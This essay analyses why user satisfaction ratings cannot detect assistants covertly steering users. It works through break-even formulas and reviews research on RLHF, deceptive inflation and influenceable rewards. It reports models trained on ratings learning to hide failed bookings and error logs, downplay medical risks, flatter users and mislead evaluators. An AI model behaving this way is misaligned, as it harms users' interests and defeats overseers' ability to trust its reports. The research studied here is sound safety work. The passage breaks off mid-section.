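# Why user satisfaction feedback cannot catch undetected steering in assistant training

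## What satisfaction feedback measures and what counts as undetected steering

Companies that build AI assistants train and choose their models partly on satisfaction feedback, meaning any signal of how pleased users are, such as a thumbs-up, a survey score, or a return visit the next week. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a laptop under $900 that can handle video editing. The assistant recommends one brand for a reason the user cannot see, perhaps an instruction from a retailer, even though a rival laptop would do the same work for $150 less. The user buys the recommended laptop, finds that it works, and sincerely clicks thumbs-up. The company cannot detect the steering from that click, because the user gave it without knowing about the cheaper laptop.

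### How a click becomes training pressure

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training step. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, and scores each response with one or more reward signals, which are numbers that training pushes the model to increase. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, any behavior that earns a higher score becomes more common, whether or not anyone meant to encourage it.

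Having people rate every answer a model produces in training would take too long, so developers usually build a reward model, a second model that learns from past human ratings to predict how people would rate a new answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an assistant to produce answers that people, or a reward model, rate highly. The ratings have mostly come from paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) lists the attractions of using feedback from users instead: it is free, it aligns with the company's commercial interests, and it could make the assistant fit each person better.

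In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users leave on chatbot messages. The model takes the latest prompt and reply, plus up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and predicts the probability of a Love reaction. Accuracy affects its predictions only to the extent that it affected users' reactions, and Han and colleagues found the model poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. A reward model trained the same way on laptop advice would learn from the recommendations and customers' satisfaction, without a price list to check the advice against.

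The common signals differ a good deal in what they can pick up.

| Signal | When it arrives | Who supplies it | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji reaction | Usually during the conversation | The few users who choose to click | Approval or disapproval of one answer |
| Survey | Whenever the company asks | Users who get an invitation and reply | A stated opinion, partly shaped by the question |
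| Retention (the share of users who come back after a given time) | Days or weeks later | Every user, without any effort | Whether the person returned |

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot messages in the Meta data received a heart. *Feedback by Design* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that thumbs and short replies are noisy, sparse and skewed toward coarse verdicts of accept or reject. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes the signal the company records as Y = Y\* × T, where Y\* is 1 if the user likes the answer and T is 1 if the user acts on that. A zero can therefore come from a dissatisfied user or from a contented one who never clicks. The paper proposes a statistical correction to recover Y\* from such data. This correction would not detect steering, because the laptop buyer really is content and even a perfect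 measurement of contentment would be positive.

Retention looks more promising because it is measured late enough to reflect some consequences. If the laptop dies in a week, the user may not return. But retention only reflects consequences that the user notices and traces back to the assistant, and a user who overpays by $150 does neither. Retention also partly repeats what the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks recorded. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's first-day thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds of retention, and the same rise in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds. When both clicks and retention favour a new model, a company should not treat them as independent evidence.

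A rating's influence on training depends on how the developer uses it. It can be the whole training target, as when Williams and colleagues trained models on thumbs ratings from simulated users. Other developers combine it with other scores. Han and colleagues gave the Love score a weight of 0.1 in one model and 0.3 in another, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The helpfulness and safety scores came from reward models trained on annotators' judgements. If annotators can detect steering that users miss, their judgements might catch it in a mixture like this.

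Companies can also use ratings to decide which model to release. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a launch and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for Meta's social chat characters. Each version typically gets 10% of traffic, and after a week the team compares how regularly users engaged and how much active users engaged. Although a launch test doesn't change the model itself, a company that keeps the better-liked version, update after update, is selecting for whatever pleases users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises this worry about recommender systems, where repeated retraining and tuning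 could favour long-term manipulation even if each step optimises only a short-term metric.

### What counts as steering

Steering means moving a user's belief or choice in a direction set by something other than the user's interests or the evidence. It is undetected if the user has not noticed it by the time they give feedback. The detection rate is the share of steered users who notice by then.

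Undetected steering is close to manipulation, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* as hidden influence. To manipulate people is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it even by trying. Persuasion and coercion are both open, since the persuader offers reasons to weigh and the coercer removes the other acceptable options. We learn that we were manipulated only afterwards, "if we ever find out at all". Susser and colleagues add that people who do find out feel played, so we would expect them to give quite different ratings from the ones they gave before.

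They also hold that manipulation damages autonomy. A published reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, objects that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs empirical proof. This disagreement doesn't affect what ratings can show, because a thumbs-up records neither the manipulation nor any loss of autonomy.

More useful for measurement is the scheme of Carroll and colleagues, who sort notions of manipulation along four axes:

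- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. It may still fail to learn the behaviour.
- **Intent.** A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change his or her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
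- **Harm.** On one definition they review, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

In the laptop case, covertness is high, the harm is $150, and intent is unknown. The retailer has an obvious motive, but the model has an incentive in the sense above only if favouring the brand increases its reward, and we don't yet know whether it does.

As defined here, steering is undetected if the user hasn't noticed it when they give feedback. The definition leaves out intent for practical reasons, because Carroll and colleagues report no consensus on how to define or measure it in an AI system, and the user's click would be the same either way. Harm has to be measured separately, by how well the outcome serves the user's own goals regardless of their rating, which economists would call true utility. The definition is also looser than hidden influence because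 it includes steering the user could have discovered. A buyer who could have found the cheaper laptop with five minutes of searching, but didn't, still counts as not having noticed.

Carroll and colleagues give two reasons to distrust what people say when asked whether they noticed steering. People may be wrong about how a system works, and a question about one specific influence makes them more likely to say yes. A detection rate based on such a leading question will tend to be too high.

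Honest persuasion and plain error are easy to confuse with steering. Honest persuasion can change a user's mind just as much, but it works through reasons the user can inspect, and the evidence determines which option it favours. If the assistant had argued for the more expensive laptop because of its better screen, and the screen really was better for video editing, that would be persuasion. Plain error has no consistent direction, so an assistant that misremembers battery life will sometimes favour one brand and sometimes another. If its mistakes consistently favour one brand, they meet the definition of steering, even if nobody planned them.

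Sycophancy needs the most care to distinguish from undetected steering. It means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It follows the user's existing view or vanity and is often visible, since people may recognise flattery and enjoy it anyway. The best-known failure of satisfaction feedback, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, was a case of sycophancy. High ratings for flattery are therefore weak evidence by themselves of how users rate influence they have not noticed. Sycophancy and undetected steering can overlap, as when an assistant flatters a customer into a purchase, but a study has to show the hidden steering separately.

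### Where steering can come from

One source of steering is the operator, a business that builds a product on a company's model and can place instructions ahead of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, users may be unaware of these instructions and may have different goals from the business that wrote them. In one example, a shop tells its assistant not to bring up other stores and to steer the conversation to the shop's own products, and OpenAI treats obedience as correct. A customer on the shop's own website will probably guess that the assistant has such instructions, so this steering has a high detection rate. In another example, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the override.

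OpenAI does not allow its models to pursue revenue or upselling for the company as a goal. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats a commitment never to use hidden system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity. These rules cover what the company intends, but OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that breaks them.

That concession points to a second source, a bias that the model picks up in training. Language models learn from human writing, some of it manipulative, and Carroll and colleagues note that manipulation is difficult to filter out because it can be subtle. A model could pick up a preference for one laptop brand in the same way, from many enthusiastic reviews, without anyone choosing it.

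Optimizing for ratings can itself produce steering. Carroll and colleagues discuss this as feedback tampering, in which the system influences the user to give better feedback without making the user better off. Williams and colleagues simulated a booking assistant whose booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and tends to give bad feedback when told about it. The assistant can avoid the bad rating by asking whether the user is sure about going to New York in this weather. It steers the user to get a better rating, with no advertiser or biased review involved.

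### Two claims that need different evidence

People who worry about satisfaction feedback often confuse the claim that it fails to penalise undetected steering with the stronger claim that it rewards such steering. Suppose 80 in 100 laptop buyers click thumbs-up whether or not the assistant steered them. Training on these clicks then neither discourages nor encourages steering, so a bias from an instruction or from old reviews survives. If instead 83 in 100 click thumbs-up with steering and 80 without, training favours steering and can turn a rare accident into a habit. Steering of the booking-assistant kind requires the stronger claim to be true, but a retailer's hidden instruction can steer buyers even if only the weaker one is.

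To support the weaker claim, a study should randomly assign people to a steered or an unsteered version and show, using evidence other than their ratings, that the steering changed their choices. It should then check who noticed the steering and compare ratings between the two versions, both among all participants and among those who did not notice. The comparison has to be precise enough to rule out a drop in ratings large enough to matter in practice, and a non-significant difference among forty volunteers would not be enough to do that.

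The stronger claim requires ratings to rise because of the steering. Steered answers often also sound more confident or friendlier, and users may be rewarding the tone. A good experiment holds the tone fixed and varies only the direction of the advice. Alternatively, researchers can train the same model with and without user ratings and check whether steering increases only in the version trained on ratings. In either design, even a very small difference can matter. With at least a million prompts in each arm, the A/B test by Han and colleagues detected a rise in the Love rate from 0.1% to about 0.11%. A company can select on a gap that small, but a laboratory study of a few hundred people would miss it.

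## What a reward based on users' perceptions can and cannot penalise

A user can only rate what they perceive and what they believe about it, so the laptop buyer's lost $150 had no effect on the click.

### The equal-reward argument

A user's rating depends mostly on how good they believe the advice was, so steering that doesn't change this belief is unlikely to change the rating. A buyer steered to brand A thinks it was the right choice. Without steering, the same buyer would have bought brand B and thought the same of it. If the buyer would be equally pleased either way, the expected reward is the same with and without steering, so training on this reward does not discourage steering.

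If steering also makes the answer look better, steered answers score higher and training favours them. This could happen if the assistant leaves out drawbacks that an honest comparison would mention. If some users notice and mark the answer down, their ratings count against steering, and the net effect depends on how many do so and how harshly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this. Their subject is sycophancy, but their main theorem covers any behaviour one can measure in an answer. They analyse an idealised form of RLHF, in which training raises the reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Applied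 to steering, their formula is:

new share of steered answers − old share = s(1 − s)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here s is the share of steered answers before training, M₁ is the average of e^(βr) among steered answers, M₀ is the same average among unsteered answers, and Z is the average over all answers. If steered and unsteered answers have the same distribution of rewards, M₁ equals M₀ and training doesn't change the share. A model that steered in 3% of its answers before training still steers in 3% afterwards. The factor s(1 − s) is zero for a model that never steers, so in this idealised setting training can amplify a tendency to steer but can't create one.

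Shapira and colleagues find the same pattern for best-of-N selection, where the developer leaves the model unchanged, draws several answers to each prompt and shows the user the one with the highest reward. Behaviours that are overrepresented among high-scoring answers become more common, while the frequency of behaviours unrelated to the score doesn't change.

### The break-even detection rate

Let p be the detection rate, g the amount by which steering raises the rating when the user doesn't notice, and l the amount by which it lowers the rating when the user does. On average, steering gains g(1 − p) and loses lp. Training therefore rewards steering when

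g(1 − p) > lp, which is the same as p < g/(g + l).

As an invented example, suppose that unsteered answers average 3.7 on a five-point scale, and that steered answers average 3.8 from users who don't notice the steering and 2.5 from users who do. Then g is 0.1, l is 1.2, and the break-even detection rate is 0.1/1.3, or about 7.7%.

| Detection rate | Mean rating of steered answers | Difference from unsteered answers |
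|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.80 | +0.10 |
| 2% | 3.77 | +0.07 |
| 7.7% | 3.70 | 0 |
| 20% | 3.54 | −0.16 |
| 50% | 3.15 | −0.55 |

So steering still produces a net gain in reward when one user in fifty catches the assistant and punishes it heavily. But this result is sensitive to g. If g were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the break-even detection rate would drop to 1.6%, and if g were zero, any detection would make steering a net loss. The claim that satisfaction feedback rewards undetected steering therefore requires evidence that g is positive. The weaker claim, that feedback fails to penalise it, requires only that p or l be close to zero.

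The relevant p is the detection rate among users who leave a rating, which may differ from the rate among all users. Suppose 2% of users notice the steering, and they are five times as likely as other users to leave a rating. They would then leave about 9% of the ratings, which is above the break-even rate in the example, so training would penalise the steering. If users who notice instead close the window without rating anything, p will be lower than the rate among all users.

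### How steering escapes a penalty

Once users detect steering more often than the break-even rate, the assistant can raise its score by stopping, but also by steering less or hiding it better. For example, if 20% of users notice the steering, steered answers average 3.54. The average rises to 3.70 if the assistant stops steering, and to 3.77 if it learns to steer so that only 2% notice. It might do this by recommending a laptop that costs $40 too much instead of $150, or by giving a more plausible reason for the choice. Training therefore favours the subtler steering in this example, because it scores highest.

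With g at zero, stopping would be the best option, but only by a small margin. The average penalty is 0.24 points when 20% of users notice the steering and 0.024 when 2% do. Hiding the steering better therefore removes nine-tenths of the penalty and leaves very little pressure to remove the rest.

The formula of Shapira and colleagues can also be applied to a model that does both kinds of steering. Suppose 10% of its answers steer, half of them crudely (rated 3.54) and half subtly (3.77), and the rest are honest (3.70). Steered answers then average about 3.66, which is below honest ones, but whether training reduces steering depends on β. With gentle training, where β is 1, the share of steered answers falls from 10% to 9.7%. With β at 20, it rises to about 20%, and nearly all of the remaining steering is subtle. This happens because the exponential gives more weight to the highest-scoring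 answers as β grows, and Shapira and colleagues point out that a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of the change. A company that compares the average ratings of steered and unsteered answers before training could therefore wrongly predict the effect of training.

### Why a small penalty is hard to see

Now suppose that steering has no upside in the ratings. Unnoticed steering leaves them unchanged, 2% of users notice, and those users rate one point lower. The mean falls by 0.02. A company running an A/B test could in principle see this, but it would need a lot of ratings. The usual formula for the number needed in each arm is

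n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that the test would catch a real drop of this size four times out of five. With σ at 1 and d at 0.02, n comes to about 39,000 users per arm, all of whom have to leave a rating. If only 1% of users do, the company needs 3.9 million users in each arm. A test with 10,000 ratings per arm would miss the drop about 70% of the time.

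If the assistant steers in only one conversation out of ten, the overall mean falls by 0.002, and the test needs a hundred times as many ratings to detect the drop. If the 98% who don't notice the steering rate the answer even 0.03 points higher, the mean goes up, and the company sees what looks like an improvement.

A company that finds the drop still has to work out what caused it, since slower replies or a slightly colder tone could also lower the score by 0.02 points. Written complaints would help more than the score because a user who noticed steering can describe it, but someone has to read the complaints and pick out the ones about steering.

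Unlike a release decision, training does not need statistical significance, and a reward model with enough data can learn from small average differences. But the reward model scores the text of an answer, and "buy brand A" can read the same whether it is honest or steered, so the model may learn to mark down every recommendation of brand A slightly, including the correct ones.

### When raters see only part of what happened

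*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete formal treatment of raters with limited information. Earlier theory assumed that people giving feedback see everything the system does. Lang and colleagues point out that this is already false for ChatGPT, whose users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages it reads.

In their model, the system produces a sequence of states, and the rater sees only a sequence of observations. From these the rater forms a belief about what happened, meaning a probability for each sequence of states that might lie behind the observations. The rater then compares two attempts at a task and tends to prefer the one with the higher expected value under that belief, with some randomness. Standard RLHF treats this preference as if it were about what really happened. As a result, Lang and colleagues prove, it trains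 the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater. (The result holds when each state always produces the same observation.)

What looks good and what is good can come apart in two directions, so the paper defines an overestimation error and an underestimation error: how far the rater's estimate lies above or below the true value, on average. It uses them to define two failures relative to a reference policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions:

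- **Deceptive inflation.** The system increases the rater's overestimation error and looks better than the reference policy as a result.
- **Overjustification.** The system reduces the rater's underestimation error but does worse in truth than the reference policy. An example is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

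Neither definition involves intent. By the central theorem, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly the best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that does not look best.

If honest and steered advice look equally good, the honest policy is also among those that look best, and the theorem does not determine which one training will find. So the paper supports the claim that feedback rewards concealment when concealment improves appearances. The case where both earn equal reward depends on the separate argument above.

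#### The hidden error log

The paper's main example is an agent that has to install a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running general computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log file. The agent can stop after installing the driver, try to install CUDA normally so that a failure shows up in the log, or try it with a short added command that discards error messages.

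Installing only the driver is worth 1 point. Installing both is worth 11. A visible CUDA failure brings the total to −4, and a hidden one to −4 − r, where r is how much the user dislikes having failures hidden from them. If the log mentions the driver and nothing else, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped early or hid a failure. Suppose the rater thinks that a hidden failure is the explanation with probability q. Then the log looks worth 1 − q(5 + r) points. Hiding looks better than a visible failure if this exceeds −4, which means

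q < 5/(5 + r).

This is the break-even condition again, with g equal to 5 and l equal to r, except that q is one rater's degree of suspicion, whereas p was the share of users who notice. With r at 1, the threshold is 5/6. Training will therefore still favour hiding a failure when the rater is 80% sure that the agent hid one, because an admitted failure is certain to look bad and a log that omits it might not.

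Lang and colleagues checked this in small simulations with a synthetic rater. When they varied the rater's suspicion and the penalty r, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to logging normally exactly where the formula predicts.

Making raters more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can lead to overjustification. When CUDA has less than a one-in-three chance of installing, the agent should install the driver and stop. But a very suspicious rater takes the resulting short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so training rewards the agent for attempting the CUDA installation in full view, although it will probably fail. The shopping equivalent might be an assistant that lists thirty laptops to prove it has no favourite, when the buyer wanted one good suggestion.

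Lang and colleagues show that if raters knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly from it, how well the agent seemed to do would match, on average, how well it actually did. They call this case unrealistic, and users of a commercial assistant are far from it, since most don't know what instructions the operator gave or how often the assistant steers.

#### What better modelling of the rater cannot recover

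The problem arises partly because standard RLHF does not account for what raters don't know. A developer might try to fix this by working out what raters believe when they see a given answer and interpreting their ratings accordingly. Lang and colleagues examine how much this could help with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs.

What a reward based on users' perceptions can penalise depends on the task. When a rater can't tell several outcomes apart, ratings reveal only the average value of those outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If a developer overestimates the value of one of these outcomes and underestimates another so that the errors cancel in the average, the estimates predict the same ratings as the true values. The paper uses "the ambiguity" to mean the set of changes to the values that leave the predicted ratings the same.

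In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The ratings are therefore consistent with an estimate in which success with error messages off is extremely valuable and success with normal logging is correspondingly bad. An agent trained on that estimate would hide errors, even though the developer had modelled the rater perfectly. In a second example, about installing a Python package, the ratings do determine the true values.

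Lang and colleagues also trained agents with a corrected version of RLHF that accounts for the rater's beliefs. Standard RLHF had failed to find the best policy in all four test cases, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that case.

In the laptop case, as in the CUDA example, an honest recommendation of brand A and a steered one can look identical on the screen. Ratings can show how much buyers value the recommendation on average, given what they suspect, but not that the steered version is worth $150 less. To learn that, the company has to check something the buyer didn't see, such as the rival's price.

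Lang and colleagues assume that raters compute expected values over everything that might have happened. They acknowledge that real people don't do this, but expect reality to be at least as bad as their model predicts. They also assume that the system can't directly tell the rater how things went. A shopping assistant mostly does just that, because most of what the buyer knows about the laptops comes from its answer.

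### Rewards the assistant can change

In the error-log example, the rater's values stay fixed and the agent only controls what the rater sees. A conversation can also change what the user wants. A buyer may start out caring mostly about price and become convinced that anyone who edits video must have the brightest possible screen. If the assistant then recommends a bright, expensive laptop, the buyer rates the recommendation by the new standard.

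Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person has a different reward function for each "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another, so the developer has to choose which version of the person should judge the result.

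Their standard example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time a system shows him one, he scores it at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them and has at least three steps to recover the initial loss, it does best by converting him, even though the original Bob would never have agreed to this.

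Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF for language models resembles a "final reward" objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it. By then, the answer has already influenced them. This objective is attractive because people often judge better in retrospect, but it ignores what they thought beforehand, so it does not restrict how the system influences them. Under this objective, converting Bob is optimal even with a single step. A rating given immediately after a shopping conversation works the same way. This is one way the gain g can be positive without the user noticing anything wrong.

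Judging the system by the person's original preferences causes what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer records his preferences, the system will act to keep him believing in them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and every one either allows influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing, so in Bob's case the system can only do nothing.

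This dilemma is harder to resolve for some kinds of steering than for others. There may be no neutral way to say whether a buyer should care about screen brightness. But suppose a buyer wanted to save money both before and after the conversation, and the assistant steered them by withholding a price. The developer then needs only a way to check the price, without having to decide whether the buyer's earlier or later preferences should count.

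### When training creates an incentive to control opinions

A reward can depend on users' opinions without giving the system an incentive to change them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for when such an incentive is possible. The test uses a diagram of the system's decision, the things it affects and the reward, with an arrow wherever one directly influences another. The system can have an incentive to control a variable, such as the user's opinion, only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward.

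They apply this to a recommender system that maximises clicks. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the path exists. For example, emotional users may be easier to predict, so a system could get more clicks by showing posts that provoke emotion. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an earlier version of this work, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note that designers can do little about the first link, because content will influence opinions whatever the designers do. They can remove the second link by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Shifting the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward.

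The click model's predictions must exclude the effect of earlier posts on later clicks, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts offered one at a time. Carey and colleagues warn that the system may still end up changing the user's opinion if the reward depends on a proxy for it, meaning another variable that moves together with that opinion.

When an assistant is trained on ratings, its answer changes what the user believes about the product, and that belief affects whether they give a thumbs-up. This effect is harder to remove from the reward than it is in a news feed, because a good answer about laptops is supposed to change what the user believes about them. A score based only on the user's earlier beliefs would give the assistant no credit for teaching them anything.

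The test has two limits that matter when distinguishing a reward that fails to penalise steering from one that rewards it. First, it shows only that an incentive is possible, and Everitt and colleagues say plainly that it can't compare the strength of different incentives. For a particular influence on users to become an actual goal, it must also raise expected reward, a condition that *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) sets out for news and media feeds. Checking this condition requires measuring g. Second, the test leaves out side effects. A system may shift opinions in a consistent direction as a by-product of something else, even when those opinions have no path to its reward. A brand bias picked up from old reviews would be an example. Cutting the path from opinions to reward removes the incentive to steer for better ratings, but it doesn't remove the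 brand bias.

### Equal reward as mere indifference

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that it matters much. If steered and unsteered answers earn the same reward, training does not favour either, so a model that rarely steers will continue to do so rarely.

This is correct for training on ratings alone, and it follows from the theorem of Shapira and colleagues. But ratings are rarely the only influence on a product. An operator may have instructed the assistant to favour a brand, or the company may earn a commission on sales. Suppose the company compares two versions of the assistant with the same satisfaction score, and the one that steers brings in 1% more revenue. The company will then choose the version that steers, however little weight it gives revenue, because satisfaction gives it no reason to prefer the other. It may even take the unchanged satisfaction score as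 proof that the change did no harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a more general reason for concern. They model a person who values several things in a world of limited resources, and a system whose reward covers only some of them. They identify conditions under which optimising such a reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Intuitively, the system takes resources from whatever the reward leaves out. A buyer's money is one such resource. If the reward counts satisfaction and sales but not what the buyer could have saved, the system can increase sales by overcharging without penalty, up to the point where buyers notice.

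The worry therefore depends on whether other pressures encourage steering and nothing else opposes them. Ratings that don't penalise undetected steering are much less of a concern for a company that earns no commissions and whose annotators check recommendations against real prices. Carroll and colleagues note, however, that strong economic incentives will often be at odds with users' well-being. Companies with such incentives most need a training signal that counteracts them.

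### Whether users learn over time

One view is that later ratings and retention will reveal steering that immediate ratings miss, because users can respond to the consequences of bad advice. A shopper who overpays, for example, may find out, lose trust and leave.

Training a system over a longer horizon penalises influence only when the resulting harm lowers its reward. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement today but later erodes trust in the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because the loss of trust eventually lowers its reward. Carroll and colleagues, who discuss this example, say it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But longer horizons also give a system more time to influence people and to gain reward from doing so.

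As with retention, that depends on the user noticing the cost of a steered purchase and tracing it to the assistant. Suppose one buyer in ten later comes across the cheaper laptop, and one in five of those blames the assistant rather than their own haste or a new sale. Then 2% of buyers have learned what happened, well below the 7.7% break-even rate in the earlier example. A hindsight rating, given after the user knows how the decision turned out, helps with the timing but can't reflect outcomes the user never sees. Buyers can't judge the quality of what economists call credence goods, such as many repairs and medical treatments, even after using them.

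The objection is strongest for advice that people can check easily and often. Someone who asks for a restaurant every week will soon know if the suggestions are bad, and the detection rate could easily exceed the break-even rate. The objection is weakest for rare, expensive decisions with no visible alternative, like choosing a mortgage or a surgeon.

Users may also learn to distrust assistants in general and discount every recommendation, honest or not. Ratings then fall by a similar amount for both kinds of answer, so training still doesn't favour the honest ones.

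## Models trained to maximise users' ratings

The break-even condition depends on g, the amount by which unnoticed steering raises a rating. Researchers can't derive g from theory, but they can learn something about it by training a model on ratings and checking whether it misleads people more often afterwards.

### An early test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. Reward models built from human judgements scored the story model's outputs during training. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how people check code. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students to judge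 whether the outputs were correct, and paid more for correct judgements. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers about stories that they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The story model had become better at inventing convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own quick tests. These were errors rather than steering, but training seemed to have made them harder to notice.

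The story result has not held up. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average story had about 5,000. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded plausible. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original code, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

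Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but it was not enough to make the newer model worse. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found milder cuts in the programming task, affecting about a third of the problems.

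Wen and colleagues defended limiting the reward model's information as realistic, because people in a hurry can't check a long text either. The argument is somewhat convincing for users, since a laptop buyer has no more access to the price list than this reward model had to the story. But a developer who pays annotators would normally show them the text. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, and more relevant to training on ratings from people who can't check. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead users.

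### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues studied users' feedback directly. Standard RLHF trains models on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, but users of a deployed assistant usually rate one answer at a time. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

KTO compares the model in training with a fixed earlier copy of itself. Let u be the logarithm of how many times more likely the current model is than the copy to give a certain answer, and let z be the model's average drift from the copy. Training then tries to increase

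σ(k(u − z)) for an answer labelled good, and σ(k(z − u)) for an answer labelled bad.

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and k sets how steep it is. Training makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Because the curve flattens at both ends, there is little gain from further changing the probability of an answer when training has already changed it a lot. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge gains and losses against a reference point and are less sensitive to changes further from it.

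Williams and colleagues repeated the following steps until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The current model talks to simulated users.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO updates the model on these labels.

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. The same model played the user in three of the four settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so in the fourth, action advice. Another model wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations, so the assistant had to learn general habits rather than memorise replies.

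| Setting | What pleases the simulated user | What the assistant learned | Average rating before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Approval of a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish | 4.30 → 8.61 |
| Booking | A reply that mentions no error | To hide a failed booking | 2.91 → 8.28 |
| Action advice | A pleasant experience after taking a risk | To play down the danger | 8.35 → 9.50 |
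| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views | 6.76 → 9.62 |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In therapy talk and political questions, it was sycophancy, because the users could see the approval and wanted it. Action advice is closer to steering because the user starts out undecided. In one conversation, a transplant patient asks whether to skip a daily dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained assistant replies that one missed dose probably won't matter much, and the patient skips it and reports feeling wonderful. A rating given at that point reflects the patient's relief but not the risk to the organ. The researchers made every risky choice feel good at first, which they admit is unrealistic.

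### The failed booking

The booking setting comes closest to undetected steering, because only the assistant can see that the booking tool has failed. The tool always fails, whether the user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and admitting the error tends to get a bad rating.

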